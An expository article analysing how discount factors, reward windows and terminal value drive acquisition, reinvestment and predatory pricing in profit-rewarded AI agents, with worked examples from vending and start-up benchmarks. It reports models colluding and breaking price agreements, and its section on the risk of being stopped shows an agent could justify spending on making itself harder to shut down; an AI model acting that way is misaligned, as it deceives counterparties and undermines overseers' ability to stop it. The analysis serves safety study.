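# Time horizon and discounting as causes of acquisitive behaviour in AI agents rewarded on profit

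## What do horizon and acquisition mean for an agent rewarded on profit?

An AI agent's time horizon is how far into the future results count when it chooses what to do. For an agent rewarded on profit, the horizon affects whether it spends money now on customers, equipment, stock or a hold over rivals that will bring in more money later. That decision also interests people who work on AI safety. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests language models on running a simulated vending machine, partly because many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI depend on an agent's ability to raise capital. The horizon thesis holds that how much an agent rewarded on profit acquires depends more on the reward's horizon than on its metric, meaning the quantity that the reward measures (revenue, cash profit, net worth or number of users).

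### Reward, return and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A rule called the policy determines its action in each situation. An episode is one complete run, after which the environment resets. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards, and training adjusts the policy to increase it. In a language-model agent, the policy is the model, and an action is usually a message or a tool call, such as a database query or an order to a supplier.

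Many definitions of the return give later rewards less weight. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every period of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 every reward counts equally. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also justifies discounting on the mathematical ground that a γ below 1 keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite in a task that never ends.

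The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which researchers use as a rough measure of how far ahead rewards still matter. *POMRL* (2022) uses this formula for the effective planning horizon. It gives 10 periods for γ = 0.9 and 100 periods for γ = 0.99. In both cases about a third of the total weight lies beyond the horizon, so it is not a cut-off. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of periods needed to contain all but a chosen fraction ε of the weight. For ordinary discounting, this is the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up.

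| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | 10 periods | 100 periods |
| Periods that contain 95% of the weight | 29 | 299 |
| Present weight of $1 earned after 12 periods | $0.28 | $0.89 |
| Present weight of $1 earned after 50 periods | $0.005 | $0.61 |

Changing γ alone can reverse which choice is best, and the preference can reverse twice as γ rises. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork at which the right-hand branch yields nothing, then a gain of 50, then a loss of 50. That branch's return is 50γ − 50γ², which is zero at γ = 0, peaks at 12.5 when γ = 0.5, and falls back to zero at γ = 1. The left-hand branch is better for very short-sighted and very far-sighted agents, and the right-hand branch is better for those in between. A company that exploits its customers to raise one quarter's profit and then loses them faces a similar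 sequence of payments. Lengthening a very short horizon could make that strategy more attractive, and lengthening it further could then make it less attractive.

### Four meanings of "horizon"

Writers on AI agents use "horizon" for at least four quantities.

Episode length is measured in steps. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) caps it at T turns, after which a verifier scores the whole attempt. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use "horizon" similarly, for the number of sequential decisions a task requires.

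The reward window is a stretch of business time: the days, months or years of trading whose results enter the reward.

The discount factor sets how quickly the weight of a reward falls with delay.

Planning reach is how far ahead the agent can work out the consequences of its actions. In the LessWrong discussion of *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, the researcher TurnTrout (2019) said that by "farsightedness" he meant the discount factor, and he distinguished it from a limit on how many steps ahead an agent can plan. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) discusses a matching property of environments, the effective planning window, which is the smallest number of steps an agent must look ahead to act optimally. An agent whose planning reach is shorter than that window can miss good investments even if its reward gives the distant future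 full weight. The "time horizon" in news about AI progress instead measures capability, as the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes at a fixed success rate.

These quantities can vary independently. In Vending-Bench, each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. An episode of 50 steps would cover about four hours of trade if the agent used only the quickest tools, more than ten days if it used only the slowest, and 50 days if it only waited. In a simulation with one decision a week, 50 steps would cover almost a year. Backlund and Petersson capped their runs at 2,000 messages rather than a fixed number of days, so the business time in a run depended on which tools the model used. OpenAI's o3-mini got furthest, at 222 days.

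Other benchmarks fix the business time but not the number of steps. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software start-up for 500 days and allows the agent unlimited turns within each simulated week. *Vending-Bench 2*, a successor to the vending test, runs for a full simulated year, according to Epoch AI's page on it.

The unit of discounting matters for the same reason. If a trainer discounts reward by γ = 0.95 per turn, the effective horizon is 20 turns. That is two days of business for an agent that takes ten turns a day, and twenty weeks for an agent that takes one turn a week.

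### Acquisition, leverage and harvesting

An agent makes an acquisition when it gives up reward now to gain money, assets, customers or leverage that it can use later. The start-up in CEO-Bench begins with $1 million and no customers. Its spending on advertising is an acquisition because the money is spent immediately, while the subscribers it attracts pay over later billing cycles. Its spending on research is also an acquisition, because projects take days or weeks to improve the product.

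Leverage is a position that lets the agent dictate terms to others. For example, an agent that runs vending machines gains leverage from an exclusive contract with the only wholesaler in town, because rivals must then accept its terms or go without stock. A second vending machine is an asset but doesn't give the agent that control. Money and leverage both add to what TurnTrout calls power, the ability to achieve goals in general.

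An agent is acquisitive if it acquires more than its current operations need, whatever its motive. In the Vending-Bench run with the highest net worth, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet accumulated more and more products in storage. When the vending machine ran low, it ordered new goods even though it had stock in reserve, which Backlund and Petersson took as a sign of some mismanagement. A surplus of assets can therefore come from poor bookkeeping as well as from a long horizon.

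In harvesting, by contrast, the agent runs down customers, stock or goodwill to turn them into profit now. An agent in CEO-Bench can put more advertisements in its product, which brings in money at once but lowers the quality that customers perceive. It can also cut spending on support or development, which later leads to cancellations and a damaged reputation. The same agent may build a customer base early in an episode and harvest it towards the end.

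Dishonesty is separate from both horizon and acquisition. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a contest in which several models ran competing machines and could email one another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Breaking the deal may have misled its rivals, but any extra sales would have brought in money immediately, with no sacrifice beforehand. An agent can also buy up a rival's supplier at a fair price without lying. Counting lies and broken agreements is therefore a poor way to measure how acquisitive an agent is.

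### How trainers reward language-model agents

Textbooks usually set a horizon with the discount factor, γ, but in recent work on language models γ often has no effect because researchers set it to 1. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) places the reward on the final token (a word or part of a word) of the model's answer, sets γ = 1 and describes that setting as common practice. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains that researchers use this setting so that long answers are not penalised relative to short ones. The sample code in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes that γ is often 1.0 in this kind of training.

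Agents that make many tool calls mostly follow the same pattern. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, describe a single outcome reward at the end as the standard recipe for such long tasks. This is partly because of a popular training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at one task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, explain that researchers usually extend GRPO to many turns by treating the whole interaction as one action, which fixes γ at 1 and allows only one reward per attempt. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise assigns the final reward to every intermediate response.

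There are exceptions. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) discounts rewards turn by turn, and GiGPO uses γ = 0.95 by default. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, includes γ in its general formula for training agents, though the formula also permits γ = 1. *Marathoner* (2026) adds a bonus of 0.5 to a pass-or-fail reward when another language model judges that the agent did highly valuable work late in a long run. The bonus depends on when the agent did the work, regardless of when the benefits arrive.

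The evidence on commercial models is thinner. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that the makers of Kimi K2.5 have disclosed using a reward for the task outcome plus two auxiliary rewards, which they reduce to zero so that the final policy optimises the task alone. It also warns that the disclosure is too sparse for anyone to reproduce the training. A reward at the end with γ = 1 is therefore probably the default, but this default comes largely from research on coding, search, mathematics and everyday software tasks, and it may not hold for every agent a company might train to run a business.

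Where it does hold, the reward window takes the place of the discount factor. Suppose a trainer rewards an agent once, at the end of an episode, for its total profit over W days. Write p₁ for the profit of the first day and V for the terminal value, the credit that the reward gives for whatever the agent still holds at the end. With γ = 1 the return is

G = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_W + V

The window works as a discounting rule with a weight of 1 up to day W and 0 afterwards. A dollar earned on day 2 counts as much as a dollar earned on day W, but a dollar that would arrive on day W+1 counts only if V includes it.

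Under this rule, unlike ordinary discounting, the agent's horizon shrinks as the end approaches, so a purchase that would be profitable if made in the first month may not be if made in the last. With γ = 0.99 per day, 95% of the weight always lies within the next 299 days. With a 500-day window, 95% of the weight lies within the next 475 days at the start, but within the next 95 days when 100 remain.

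A per-turn discount on top of such a reward would favour attempts with fewer turns. It would not restore the usual preference for early profit, since the final total already weights all the days equally. Ma and colleagues measured this effect on AppWorld, a set of tasks across simulated everyday apps. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 1 in their method increased the rate of completed tasks by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for models of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. With γ = 0.95, the two smaller models produced attempts 9% and 20% shorter than models trained with GRPO did, and the drop in completed tasks was mainly among the medium and hard ones. Liu and colleagues found that the same pressure can help in a game of guessing a number between 1 and 50, where lower values of γ pushed the agent towards binary search, the quickest strategy. For an agent that runs a company over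 a fixed period, the discount would penalise analysis and deliberation but would not change the payback period of an investment.

Liu and colleagues add that researchers who use GRPO get efficient behaviour by tuning the maximum number of turns. If every turn advances the business clock, lowering the maximum also shortens the reward window, perhaps without the trainer intending it.

### The thesis in a strong and a weak form

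The strong form of the thesis is that the time horizon, rather than the metric, determines how much an agent acquires. Acquisition should change when the trainer changes the horizon, but stay about the same when the trainer changes only the metric. The weak form concerns only profit metrics, such as cash profit and net worth. It predicts that a longer horizon leads to more acquisition wherever the environment offers investments that pay off late, and it leaves open whether a reward for revenue or users would produce heavy acquisition at any horizon.

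The strong form would fail if an agent rewarded on revenue acquired far more than an agent rewarded on cash profit with the same window, discount factor and terminal value. One reason to expect this is that revenue leaves out the cost of the advertising that produces it. The weak form is harder to refute. It would fail if lengthening only the horizon did not make profit-rewarded agents acquire more. It would also be less plausible if agents trained on short windows kept buying assets that pay off only after the window closes.

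Terminal value complicates any such test. Vending-Bench scores net worth, which includes unsold stock at its wholesale price, while Vending-Bench 2 scores the money balance at the end of the year. An agent that buys $100 of stock on the last day and sells none of it loses nothing on the first score and $100 on the second. Moving from net worth to cash changes both the metric and the terminal value. Under the thesis, terminal value is part of the horizon, so a fair comparison of metrics has to hold it constant. Otherwise, a defender of the strong form could attribute any inconvenient effect of the metric to the horizon, and no result could count against the strong form.

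A model may also fail to acquire resources because it cannot plan far enough ahead. Of the models that Chen and colleagues tested in CEO-Bench, only three ever finished above the $1 million they started with, and none matched a simple rule-based program. A model that fails to build a customer base over 500 days may have the incentive but lack the skill, so its failure counts against the thesis only if it could have made the investment profitable. Benchmarks of this kind also give the model a goal and grade the result, but don't use the grade to train it. They therefore show how a model pursues a goal over a set period, but only indirectly what it would have learned from a reward with that horizon.

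## When does an acquisition pay for itself?

An acquisition pays for itself when the rewards it brings within the agent's horizon are worth at least what the agent gave up to get it. For an ordinary purchase, such as an advertisement that wins a subscriber, the calculation needs only a price, a profit margin, a cancellation rate and a horizon.

### Buying a customer

Suppose that an agent can win a customer by spending c now. The customer brings in a margin of m in the next period and, after each payment, stays for another period with probability r. The chance of a payment h periods from now is therefore r^(h−1), and discounting multiplies its weight by γ^h. If H periods remain in the reward window, the expected payments are worth

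mγ + mγ(γr) + mγ(γr)² + … + mγ(γr)^(H−1) = mγ(1 − (γr)^H) / (1 − γr)

The sum has this short form because each term is γr times the one before it. The acquisition pays for itself if the sum is at least c.

Suppose a customer costs 100 to acquire, brings in 12 a period and stays from one period to the next with probability 0.95. Without discounting, the expected payments total 96.3 after ten periods and 103.5 after eleven, so the acquisition pays for itself only if at least eleven periods remain. If no customer ever left, nine periods would be enough.

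With no end date, (γr)^H shrinks to zero and the rule becomes mγ/(1 − γr) ≥ c, or equivalently γ ≥ c/(m + rc). In the example, the threshold for γ is 100/107, or about 0.935, an effective horizon of about 15 periods. The next table combines discounting with a limited window.

| Discount factor γ | Value of the customer with no end date | Shortest window in which buying pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240.0 | 11 periods |
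| 0.99 | 199.7 | 12 periods |
| 0.95 | 116.9 | 19 periods |
| 0.94 | 105.4 | 27 periods |
| 0.93 | 95.8 | none |

Lowering γ from 1 to 0.99 has little effect here, but lowering it from 0.94 to 0.93 stops the agent from buying. A trainer who tried only two or three values could easily conclude that the discount factor has no effect, or that it alone determines whether the agent buys.

The horizon also makes no difference to whether some purchases are worthwhile. Without discounting, a customer brings in at most m/(1 − r) on average. If the probability of staying falls from 0.95 to 0.85, that maximum drops from 240 to 80, and no agent should pay 100 for the customer, however patient it is. An agent that declines to advertise may therefore be short-sighted, or it may have learned that customers leave before they repay the cost of acquiring them.

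Marketers call the left side of the rule customer lifetime value. O'Reilly's *Estimating Customer Lifetime Value (CLV)*, an appendix to a book on managing customers as investments, also starts by assuming a constant margin, constant retention and an infinite horizon. It notes that studies conflict on whether margins rise the longer a customer stays. If margins do rise, more of the value arrives late, and an agent with a short window misses more of it. The timing of the first payment also matters slightly. The formula in Saylor Academy's *Customer Lifetime Value* multiplies the margin by the retention rate from the start, so some customers leave before paying anything. Under that convention, the customer in the example is worth 228 instead of 240, and the shortest window is twelve periods instead of eleven.

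The rule also determines how many customers an agent buys, since advertising usually gets more expensive as the easiest customers run out. Suppose there is no discounting, the first customer costs 40, and each further one costs 1 more than the last. With three periods left, a customer is worth 34.2, so the agent buys none. With 11 periods left it buys 64, with 24 it buys 130, and with no end date it buys about 200. A longer window leads to more buying in this example, but each extra period adds less, because more of the customers will have left by then.

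### Credit for what the agent still holds

A trainer can make a short window behave like a long one by adding a terminal value. Let v be the credit for each customer that the agent still has when the episode ends. The agent keeps a given customer until then with probability r^H, so the rule becomes

mγ(1 − (γr)^H) / (1 − γr) + (γr)^H v ≥ c

With three periods left and no discounting, the customer in the example is expected to pay 34.2, which leaves 65.8 of the purchase price to recover. The chance that the customer is still there at the end is about 0.857, so the credit must be at least 65.8/0.857, or about 76.7.

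| Periods left | Expected margin before the end | Smallest credit that makes buying pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 92.6 |
| 3 | 34.2 | 76.7 |
| 6 | 63.6 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 96.3 | 6.2 |
| 11 | 103.5 | 0 |

If the trainer credits each customer at the purchase price of 100, buying is profitable in every period, including the last. If the credit is 240, the agent has the same incentives as one with no end date and no discounting, because a remaining customer would go on to bring in 240.

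A credit above 240 makes the agent more acquisitive than an endless horizon would. At a credit of 300, a customer bought with one period left is worth 12 plus 0.95 × 300, or 297, which is more than an agent with no end date would ever pay. The agent would then have a reason to spend all its remaining cash on new customers just before the close. Even a credit that is right on average can reward bad acquisitions, because it depends on which customers the agent has on the final day. The agent could collect it by signing up people for a cheap trial that they will cancel the next morning.

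Terminal value also affects harvesting. Suppose an extra charge would bring in 50 at once but drive an existing customer away. With no terminal value, a customer is worth 54.3 with five periods left and 44.5 with four, so the agent imposes the charge in the last four periods. If the trainer credits the agent with 77 for each customer who remains at the end, a customer is worth about 85 even with one period left, and the charge is no longer profitable.

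### Ploughing profit back

The purchase rule treats each customer separately, but a growing business can use the profit from its existing customers to buy new ones. Economists have studied this choice for whole economies. Dobell (1969), in *Some Characteristic Features of Optimal Control Problems in Economic Theory*, describes a country whose planners choose what fraction of national income to save, from 0 to 1. Saving adds machines that raise later income, but it reduces consumption now.

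The equivalent problem for a profit-rewarded agent is simple enough to solve by hand. The business earns a profit flow of x a month. The agent reinvests a fraction u of it and takes out the rest, and its reward is the total it takes out by the end of the episode, at time T. Each unit of profit it reinvests raises the monthly profit flow by k. The reward therefore accumulates at the rate (1 − u)x, and the profit flow grows at the rate kux. *The Pontryagin Maximum Principle for Optimal Multiprocesses with Continuous States* (2015) sets up this model with k = 1.

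The best plan depends on the shadow price p, which is the further reward that one extra unit of profit flow would bring over the rest of the episode. A unit of profit is worth 1 if the agent takes it out and kp if the agent reinvests it, so reinvesting is better whenever kp is above 1. This comparison is the same for every unit of profit earned at a given moment, so the agent reinvests either all of it or none.

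Near the end, the agent takes everything out. An extra unit of profit flow then yields 1 a month for the remaining months, so p equals the number of months left. The switch comes when kp falls to 1, which is 1/k months before the end. *Optimal control problems with free right end point* (2025) gives the same switching time for k = 1, namely T − 1.

With k = 0.1, the agent reinvests everything until ten months before the end and nothing afterwards. The next table shows the results for a business that starts with a profit flow of 1 a month.

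| Episode length | Months of full reinvestment | Total taken out | Total without reinvestment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 months | 2 | 12.2 | 12 |
| 24 months | 14 | 40.6 | 24 |
| 60 months | 50 | 1,484 | 60 |

Extending the episode beyond ten months adds months of reinvestment, while the harvesting period stays at ten months. In a 12-month episode, reinvesting raises the total by less than 2%, so training might not teach the agent to do it. In a five-year episode, an agent that didn't reinvest would miss nearly all the reward it could have earned.

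Discounting brings the switch forward. At a discount rate of ρ a month, which multiplies a reward s months away by e^(−ρs), an extra unit of profit flow with s months left is worth (1 − e^(−ρs))/ρ. Reinvestment stops when

s = −ln(1 − ρ/k) / ρ

For k = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the agent stops reinvesting about 13.9 months before the end, instead of 10 without discounting. At ρ = 0.09 it stops about 25.6 months before the end, and once ρ reaches k it never reinvests, however long the episode. The effect of discounting depends on how the discount rate compares with the rate at which the business can grow. An agent with a given γ could invest heavily in a fast-growing market and take out every dollar in a slow one.

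The all-or-nothing plan depends on reinvestment being equally productive at every size and speed. If each month's advertising works less well as the agent buys more of it, the agent will usually reinvest part of the profit and take out the rest. The two mathematical papers also treat a business in which capital has diminishing returns, so that a capital stock of x produces x^α, with α between 0 and 1. The agent still switches once from full investment to full harvesting, but at time αT − x₀^(1−α), where T is the length of the episode and x₀ is the starting stock. With α = 0.5 and a starting stock of 1, it stops investing at time 4 in an episode of length 10 and at time 49 in an episode of length 100, compared with times 9 and 99 in the model with constant returns and k = 1. A longer episode still means more investment, but in this example with diminishing returns, about half of the added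 time goes to harvesting.

Without an end date, the model with constant returns has no best time to stop investing if k is greater than ρ. An agent that switches to harvesting at time τ receives a discounted total proportional to e^((k−ρ)τ), which rises without limit as τ increases. Waiting longer is therefore always better, but an agent that waited forever would take out nothing. *Pontryagin's Maximum Principle for Infinite Horizon Optimal Control Problems with Bounded Processes* (2020) makes a version of the problem solvable by capping the total discounted profit flow over all time. Any plan that reaches the cap is then optimal, including one that invests everything up to a certain date and nothing after it.

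A similar difficulty arises without discounting. Dobell explains that several plans may then have infinite totals over an infinite future, even when an observer would clearly prefer one. Some economists instead prefer a plan whose running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This doesn't help with reinvestment under constant returns, because a plan that switches later eventually overtakes any plan that switches earlier. In practice, the size of the market would stop the growth. For an agent with a very long horizon, the amount of acquisition may therefore depend more on such limits than on the exact discount factor.

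### Paying to weaken a rival

Leverage often costs money for some time before it brings in any. For example, an agent might sell below cost until a competitor gives up, and then raise its prices. *Predatory Pricing and Recoupment* (Leslie, 2013) divides this strategy into a predation stage, in which the firm takes losses to drive competitors out, and a recoupment stage, in which it charges monopoly prices to recover those losses.

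Suppose that the agent loses L in each of n periods and gains G in every period after that. Without discounting, it breaks even after n + nL/G periods. A loss of 30 for four periods costs 120, and a later gain of 10 a period takes 12 periods to repay it, so the plan breaks even after 16. With discounting and no end date, the losses are worth L(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) and the gains Gγⁿ/(1 − γ). The plan pays if

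γⁿ ≥ L / (L + G)

In the example, γ⁴ must be at least 0.75, so γ must be at least about 0.931. Winning the customer in the earlier example required about 0.935. So an agent patient enough to invest in ordinary advertising could also be patient enough to squeeze out a rival, and a trainer could not use the discount factor to allow the first and prevent the second.

Whether the plan breaks even depends heavily on how long the rival holds out. If the rival lasts ten periods instead of four, the plan takes 40 periods to break even without discounting. With discounting and no end date, it breaks even only if γ is at least about 0.972. At γ = 0.95, the four-period plan needs a window of at least 27 periods to break even, and the ten-period plan never does.

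American courts use the same reasoning to judge whether accusations of predatory pricing are plausible. In the Supreme Court case *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), two American television makers accused 21 Japanese or Japanese-controlled companies of selling below market prices for about twenty years to drive them out. The Court described the profits forgone in such a scheme as an investment in the future. It reasoned that because the losses come first, the gains must repay them with interest, and that after twenty years of losses the companies might need about as long again to recover. It found that they had no rational motive for the scheme. Justice White dissented, partly because the majority had assumed that the companies valued profit above growth.

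The Court made this calculation part of the legal test in *Brooke Group* (1993). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, a plaintiff must show that prices are likely to rise enough afterwards to cover the cost of predation, including the time value of money. The department withdrew the report in 2009, but that did not change the Court's ruling. The report also describes an earlier argument by the economists Kenneth Elzinga and David Mills that predation attracts a profit-seeking firm only if it returns at least as much as the firm's other investments would.

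Elzinga (1988), in *The New International Economics Applied*, did the calculation for the television case with figures derived from the plaintiffs' economic studies. For colour sets, he assumed that the Japanese companies charged 38% below the normal price for ten years while their market share rose from 5% to 42%. He also assumed that they could then raise prices to between 19% and 38% above normal without their rivals producing any more, which favoured the plaintiffs' case. He set the required return at 12.2% a year, the average that Japanese manufacturers earned on their assets. On these assumptions, the companies would never recover their losses, even if the high prices lasted for ever.

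A return of 12.2% a year corresponds to an annual γ of about 0.891. Under the simple rule, the yearly gain after ten years of equal losses would then have to be at least 2.16 times the yearly loss. With no discounting, any permanent gain would eventually repay the losses, so the conclusion for colour sets depends on the required return. Less discounting would not have made the alleged scheme for black-and-white sets profitable. Demand for them was falling, and Elzinga calculated that the Japanese companies' sales at prices above the normal level would shrink to nothing by the tenth year of recoupment.

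Assuming constant losses and gains leaves out some of the difficulties of such a plan. The Court noted that a predator's losses grow as it succeeds, because it sells more units and loses money on each. If the losses in the example were 30, 45, 60 and 75, they would total 210, and breaking even would take 25 periods instead of 16. The gains may also end when new competitors arrive, and Elzinga lists how quickly rivals return among the factors that decide whether predation is profitable. If there is a 5% chance each period that a new competitor ends the agent's gains, the expected gains take until period 22 to cover the original losses of 120, without discounting. If the chance is above about 8.3%, they never do.

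Reputation, by contrast, can make fighting a rival more profitable. The U.S. Department of Justice describes economic models from the 1980s in which one fight discourages other firms from entering, because they expect the same treatment. If weakening one rival let the agent earn an extra 10 a period in each of three markets, the plan would break even after eight periods. With no end date, it would require a γ of only about 0.841. The department also reports the objection that these models rest on strict assumptions that may not hold in real markets. Still, the models show that an agent active in many markets could profit from a fight that would be too expensive in any single one.

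### Acquisitions that cost nothing at the time

The break-even rule assumes that the agent pays first and benefits later. Shortening the horizon won't discourage gains with no immediate cost, which are not strictly acquisitions but can still leave the agent with more customers, money or leverage.

An agent that asks its wholesaler for an exclusive contract, for instance, may get it for nothing. If it does, any benefit within the window makes the contract worth having, even if the window is a single period. If all the benefits come after the window ends, the agent has no reason to ask for the contract or to refuse it.

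Prepayment has a similar effect. If the customer who costs 100 to acquire pays 110 in advance for a year's subscription, the agent is immediately 10 ahead. Most of the cost of serving that customer may come later, perhaps after the window has closed.

Credit can even make an agent with a short window acquire more than one with a longer window. Suppose an advertiser charges 150 for the same customer but doesn't collect the money until period 12, and the reward counts only cash received and paid. With six periods left, the agent expects to collect 63.6 and the bill comes due after the window ends, so it buys. With 12 periods left, it expects to collect 110.3 and has to pay 150, so it doesn't. Buying is worthwhile again with 20 or more periods left. A trainer who shortened the window from 15 periods to 6 to make this agent more cautious would instead make it buy more.

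Discounting can encourage borrowing in the same way. If the reward is the change in the agent's cash balance, an agent with a γ below about 0.967 gains by borrowing 100 and repaying 150 twelve periods later, even if it leaves the money idle. A trainer can remove much of this incentive by deducting unpaid debts from the terminal value. The deduction has to cover promises as well as loans, such as a year of service that a customer has paid for in advance.

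### The risk of being stopped

A business plan may also end early because the agent's owner shuts it down, a regulator intervenes or the money runs out. If the plan continues from each period to the next with probability s, the chance that it lasts another h periods is sʰ. A payment h periods away then has a weight of γʰsʰ, as if the discount factor were γs. Dobell mentions that economists can similarly treat a person's planning horizon as a random lifetime.

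With γ = 1, the customer who costs 100 is therefore worth buying only if the run has a probability of at least 0.935 of continuing each period. If the risk of a stop is 7% a period, the agent should not buy, even though the reward is not discounted. This holds only if a stop ends the reward and the agent has learned to expect stops. An agent trained on runs that always reach their scheduled end would have had no reason to account for the risk.

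Unlike a fixed discount factor, the risk of being stopped is something the agent may be able to change. Reducing the risk from 7% to 5% a period raises the value of each customer from 95.8 to 116.9. An agent with 1,000 such customers would gain about 21,000, and could justify spending up to that amount on cash reserves, backup suppliers or making itself harder to shut down. The incentive grows with the number of customers it already has. Some acquisitions may raise the risk instead. In the television case, the Court counted the chance of being caught fixing prices among the obstacles to recovering the losses.

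### Uncertain payoffs

An agent rewarded on profit and trained to increase its average return should treat a 50% chance of gaining 10 the same as a certain gain of 5. In the predation example, if the rival gives way only half the time and the agent pays the full 120 in every case, the plan takes 28 periods to break even instead of 16. With no end date, it breaks even only if γ is at least about 0.962.

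The agent breaks even sooner if it can give up. Suppose it can tell after two periods of losses whether the rival will yield, and stops if the rival will not. It then pays 60 in half the cases and 120 in the other half, an average of 90, and breaks even after 22 periods. An agent that can recognise a failing plan can therefore justify more attempts at the same horizon than one that always carries its plans through.

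Uncertainty about how long customers will stay matters more to patient agents. Suppose that half of the new customers stay each period with probability 0.90 and the other half with probability 0.98, and that the agent can't tell them apart when it buys. With no end date and no discounting, a customer who stayed with the average probability, 0.94, would be worth 200. The true average value is 360, because the more loyal customers are worth 600 each and the others 120. Over a window of 11 periods, the true average is 101 and the estimate based on 0.94 is 99. An agent with a short window therefore loses little by using the average probability, but an agent with a long horizon would buy far too few customers if it did the same.

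## Does the metric still matter once the horizon is fixed?

The metric still matters, most of all when the horizon is short. The customer from the previous section costs 100, brings in 12 a period and stays from each period to the next with probability 0.95. We assume that serving the customer costs nothing, so revenue and margin are both 12, and that the trainer does not discount. The table shows how much buying this customer adds to the agent's expected reward. The agent buys if the figure is positive.

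| Metric | One period left | Eleven periods left | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +12 | +103.5 | +240 |
| Cash profit | −88 | +3.5 | +140 |
| Accounting profit | +7 | +48.5 | +140 |
| Number of users | +0.95 | +8.2 | +19 |
| Final net worth, customers valued at cost | +7 | +60.4 | +140 |
| Final net worth, customers not counted | −88 | +3.5 | +140 |

The accounting row spreads the purchase price evenly over 20 periods. The users row adds up the number of customers at the end of each period. For net worth, the last column gives the value that the gain approaches as the window gets longer.

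The agent's choice depends on the horizon only if it is rewarded on cash profit or on the version of net worth that works the same way. An agent rewarded on revenue or users buys at every horizon because neither metric subtracts the 100 it spends. An agent rewarded on users would even acquire a customer who never pays anything, because the purchase raises the user count.

The horizon can still affect which customers an agent rewarded on revenue prefers. A customer who pays 30 once and then leaves brings in more revenue than the customer in the example over one period, but less over three or more.

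The metric also affects how many customers the agent buys. Suppose again that the first customer costs 40 and each further one costs 1 more than the last, and that the agent has 10,000 in cash. With one period left, an agent rewarded on revenue buys 107 customers and spends almost all its money, while an agent rewarded on cash profit buys none. With eleven periods left, the agent rewarded on cash profit buys 64, so extending the horizon this far has less effect than changing the metric. With no end date, it would pay up to 240 for a customer, so it too would run out of money after buying 107.

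### Cash profit and accounting profit

Cash profit subtracts the cost of a purchase when the agent pays for it, while accounting profit can spread that cost over the purchase's useful life. If the accounts spread the 100 over 20 periods, they charge 5 to the first period, and buying the customer raises that period's profit by 7. An agent that looks only one period ahead therefore buys, as it would under any schedule of nine periods or more. Stricter accounts might also write off the remaining 95 if the customer leaves after the first payment. That would lower the expected gain to 2.25, so the agent would still buy.

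Under this metric, a longer window can make the agent less willing to buy. The next table shows the highest price at which it pays to buy a customer. It assumes that the accounts follow the 20-period schedule even when customers leave.

| Window | Highest price under cash profit | Highest price under accounting profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 12 | 240 |
| 11 periods | 103 | 188 |
| 20 periods | 154 | 154 |
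| No end date | 240 | 240 |

The accounts charge the same amount for the purchase in each of the 20 periods, but the expected income shrinks as customers leave, so the purchase looks best in the first period. Lengthening the window from one period to 20 would make this agent buy fewer customers, but would make an agent rewarded on cash profit buy many more.

Accounting profit can also remove an incentive that cash profit creates. An agent rewarded on cash profit may buy a customer for 150 on credit because the bill falls due after its window closes. If the accounts record the whole cost when the advertiser does the work, an agent with six periods left doesn't buy, because the expected income is only 63.6.

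How the accounts treat a purchase can depend on what the agent buys. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee supply chain in which language models run two farms, two roasting firms and two retailers for 90 days, each with the goal of maximizing its firm's net income. Coffee that a firm buys stays on its books as an asset until the firm sells it, so stocking up doesn't reduce income on the day of purchase. A roasting firm can also buy a one-time capacity upgrade, but the simulator deducts the full price from income immediately. If the simulator spread that cost evenly over 360 days, at most a quarter of it would fall within the run. The upgrade pays off only if the firm buys it early and can sell the extra output. The eight models tested bought it in only one of 24 runs, though the experiment doesn't show whether the accounting was the reason.

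### Profit in every period or net worth at the end

A trainer can reward an agent for its profit in each period or only for its net worth at the end. Without discounting, these amount to the same objective if both use the same values for the agent's assets. Let N₀ be the agent's net worth at the start, and N₁, N₂ and so on its net worth after each period. If profit is the change in net worth, total profit over T periods is

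(N₁ − N₀) + (N₂ − N₁) + … + (N_T − N_{T−1}) = N_T − N₀

When the profits from each period are added up, every net worth value between the first and the last cancels out, leaving final net worth minus starting net worth, N₀. The agent can't change N₀, so any plan that maximises total profit also maximises final net worth. This assumes the owner neither adds nor withdraws money. If the owner withdraws some, the trainer must add it back to final net worth.

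Likewise, an agent's cash profits add up to its final cash minus its starting cash, so the final balance in CEO-Bench measures total cash profit over the 500 days. If the trainer rewards cash profit in each period but judges the agent by net worth, the total reward differs from the gain in net worth by the change in the value of the agent's other assets minus the change in its debts.

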